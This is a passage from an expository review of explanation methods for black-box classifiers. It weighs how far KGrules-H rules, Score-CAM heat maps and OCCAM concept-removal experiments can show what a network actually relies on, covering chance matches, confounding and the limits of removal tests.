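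KGrules-H would usually find such a rule, because the full product's guarantee also covers accidental matches. In this example, merging the three positive patients produces a query with all the properties they share, which excludes p1 unless p1 has all of them too. For any one property, the chance that p3, p4 and p5 have it and p1 lacks it is 1/16, so the chance that none of the 100 properties excludes p1 is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0016. The chance is the same for p2, so KGrules-H would return an exact but meaningless rule more than 99% of the time.

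An exact match is much stronger evidence when there are more exemplars. With 20 patients, 10 of them positive, the expected number of exact matches among the same conjunctions falls to about 0.0004. Correct rules that cover only some of the positive patients are still easy to find. About 5,000 of the three-condition conjunctions would return at least three of the ten positive patients and no others. High precision is therefore weak evidence unless the rule also covers many exemplars or is simple enough that few alternatives existed. The best correct rule for the digit 5 is neither broad nor simple, since it places 23 conditions on seven lines to pick out 4 of the 250 images.

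The calculation only illustrates the danger, because real properties are not coin tosses and many depend on one another. Liartis and colleagues would like to measure statistically how likely a query is to perform well by coincidence, but they say the complex structure of the space of queries makes this hard to compute. A standard way around such difficulties is a permutation test, which would shuffle the classifier's outputs among the exemplars many times, run the algorithm on each shuffled version, and count how often it finds a rule as good as the original.

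There are ten ways to choose three of the five patients, and with the six axioms, a query can exactly describe only one of those groups, {p3, p4, p5}. A classifier that sent three patients to a doctor at random would therefore get an exact rule one time in ten. That is too often to rule out coincidence, even though an exact rule is far less likely to arise by chance with the small clinical vocabulary than with 100 random properties.

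Larger tests are also feasible. The group's public code, ails-lab's *KGRules-H*, has settings for the mushroom, CLEVR-Hans3 and MNIST datasets, and it takes the list of positive exemplars as a separate file, which anyone could replace with a shuffled list.

### Checking rules on new exemplars

The most direct way to guard against coincidence is to test the rules on annotated items that were not used to find them. The group did this only for the mushrooms. The rules from small samples missed many of the held-back mushrooms but produced no false positives, so the long rules were too strict rather than coincidental. For the coloured solids, the group used all 2,250 test pictures as exemplars, which left none for this check.

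Testing a rule on held-back items from the same source can't show whether its property is confounded with another. If patients with sore throats tend to make short recordings at one clinic, the same pattern will probably hold for the next hundred patients there, and a rule about sore throats will keep its scores even if the classifier responds only to length. The problem can be detected only with exemplars that have one property without the other.

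### Looking inside the network

Heat maps like those for the desert photographs provide a different kind of evidence, because they depend on how the network processes a particular picture. They can show that a rule mentions the wrong part of the scene. If the giraffe had made no difference in any of the photographs, the rule about animals would have been hard to defend.

The Score-CAM maps, however, don't determine which word belongs in the rule. A map that highlights a giraffe is compatible with a network that responds to animals, to giraffes, to a pattern of brown patches or to long vertical shapes. Score-CAM also needs access to the network's layers, which gives up the main advantage of a black-box method. The published maps are only a handful of examples, with no count of how many of the 273 photographs fit the pattern.

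Liartis and colleagues sensibly suggest using the rules to form suspicions about the classifier, then using heat maps to help test them. Reading a few rules takes less effort than looking through hundreds of heat maps for a pattern nobody has yet thought of. On this view a rule is a hypothesis about the classifier, which claims less than an explanation and is easier to defend.

### Removing things from the picture

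The most informative test is to change only the property in question and see whether the output changes. *OCCAM* does this with photographs, without access to the network's internals. Its models list and locate the concepts in a photograph, then an image editor removes one region at a time and fills the gap with plausible background. *OCCAM* runs the classifier on each edited photograph and takes the fall in its score for the original class as the removed concept's contribution.

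The contribution of concept k is f(x) − f(x̃), where x is the photograph, x̃ is the version without k, and f is the classifier's score for the class it originally chose.

The researchers compared the results with those of CE-FAM, a method that locates concepts using the network's activations. For each network, they took 15,380 photographs and removed the regions that each method proposed. The table gives the average fall in the score over all the concepts removed from a photograph, and the largest fall from removing any one concept.

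| Network | Average fall, CE-FAM | Average fall, OCCAM | Largest fall, CE-FAM | Largest fall, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44.18% | 47.19% | 84.14% | 93.89% |
| ResNet18 | 49.12% | 51.82% | 87.78% | 95.93% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46.20% | 49.66% | 87.04% | 96.24% |

In a second experiment, they ranked concepts by their effect relative to their size and removed up to three of the most influential ones from each photograph. The classifiers were five models that match images with text. Their accuracy fell from 64–78% to 22–29% after one removal and to 7–14% after three.

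The ontology then records each removal as a separate entry, with the size of its effect. Queries can average these effects over many photographs, for example to find which concepts matter most for pictures of macaws. Unlike a condition in an Athens rule, a concept has a high contribution here only if removing it had an effect.

Language models turned the query results into written reports about five randomly chosen classes. Four other language models and 30 people recruited online rated how well the reports fitted a set of images, on a scale from 1 to 5. Reports based on the ontology averaged 4.78, compared with 4.31 for reports based on the same measurements in plain text. The human raters' averages were closer, at 4.70 and 4.55. The raters were not experts, and the researchers say this was not a formal user study. The ratings also don't show whether a report is right about the classifier,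 because the raters judged how well it fitted the images.

### What a removal can establish

The drops in score are real effects of changing the input, and none of the Athens rules shows such an effect. But the cause of the drops is not always clear. In the macaw example, the concepts with the largest average effects include "parrot", "avian" and "macaw", while "beak" and "eye" have small ones. The report concludes that the classifier relies more on high-level cues than on the shape of the beak or eye. The effects may have a simpler explanation, because the region for "parrot" is presumably the whole bird. Removing it leaves no bird in the photograph, which would change the output of almost any bird classifier.

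The opposite error is also possible. If a classifier can recognise a macaw by either its beak or its feathers, removing one will have little effect because the other remains. Both would appear unimportant, even though the classifier uses them. Removing concepts in pairs would reveal this, but it would require many more runs.

Edited pictures may also confuse a classifier simply because they look unnatural. To address this, the researchers used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how much the original and edited collections differ statistically. The distances were small, 0.76 and 1.20 for the two datasets. But the measure compares whole collections, so a visible smudge in a particular photograph could still affect how that photograph is classified. Removing random regions of the same size would be a useful control, but the main experiments do not include one.

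Finally, a contribution is only as accurate as the region it is based on. *OCCAM* located the labelled object less often than CE-FAM on two of three networks (hit rates of 0.68 against 0.74 and 0.66 against 0.78) and more often on the third (0.68 against 0.53).

Even a perfect removal would not test an Athens rule as it stands. Under the rule about animals, having an animal is enough for "Desert Road" among the exemplars, apart from the exceptions. Removing the giraffe tests whether the animal was needed in that photograph. To test whether it is enough, one would have to add an animal to photographs that the network labels "Desert Sand". For CLEVR-Hans3, where software draws the pictures, the corresponding test would be to take a picture with a large red cube and a large cylinder, redraw it with the cube in grey, and see whether the network now outputs class 1.

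Coughs would be much harder. A dry cough may take up most of the recording, and cutting it out would leave little to classify. A sore throat has no region of its own in the audio. The nearest equivalent might be to record p3 again once the throat has healed, but by then the dyspnoea may have gone too.
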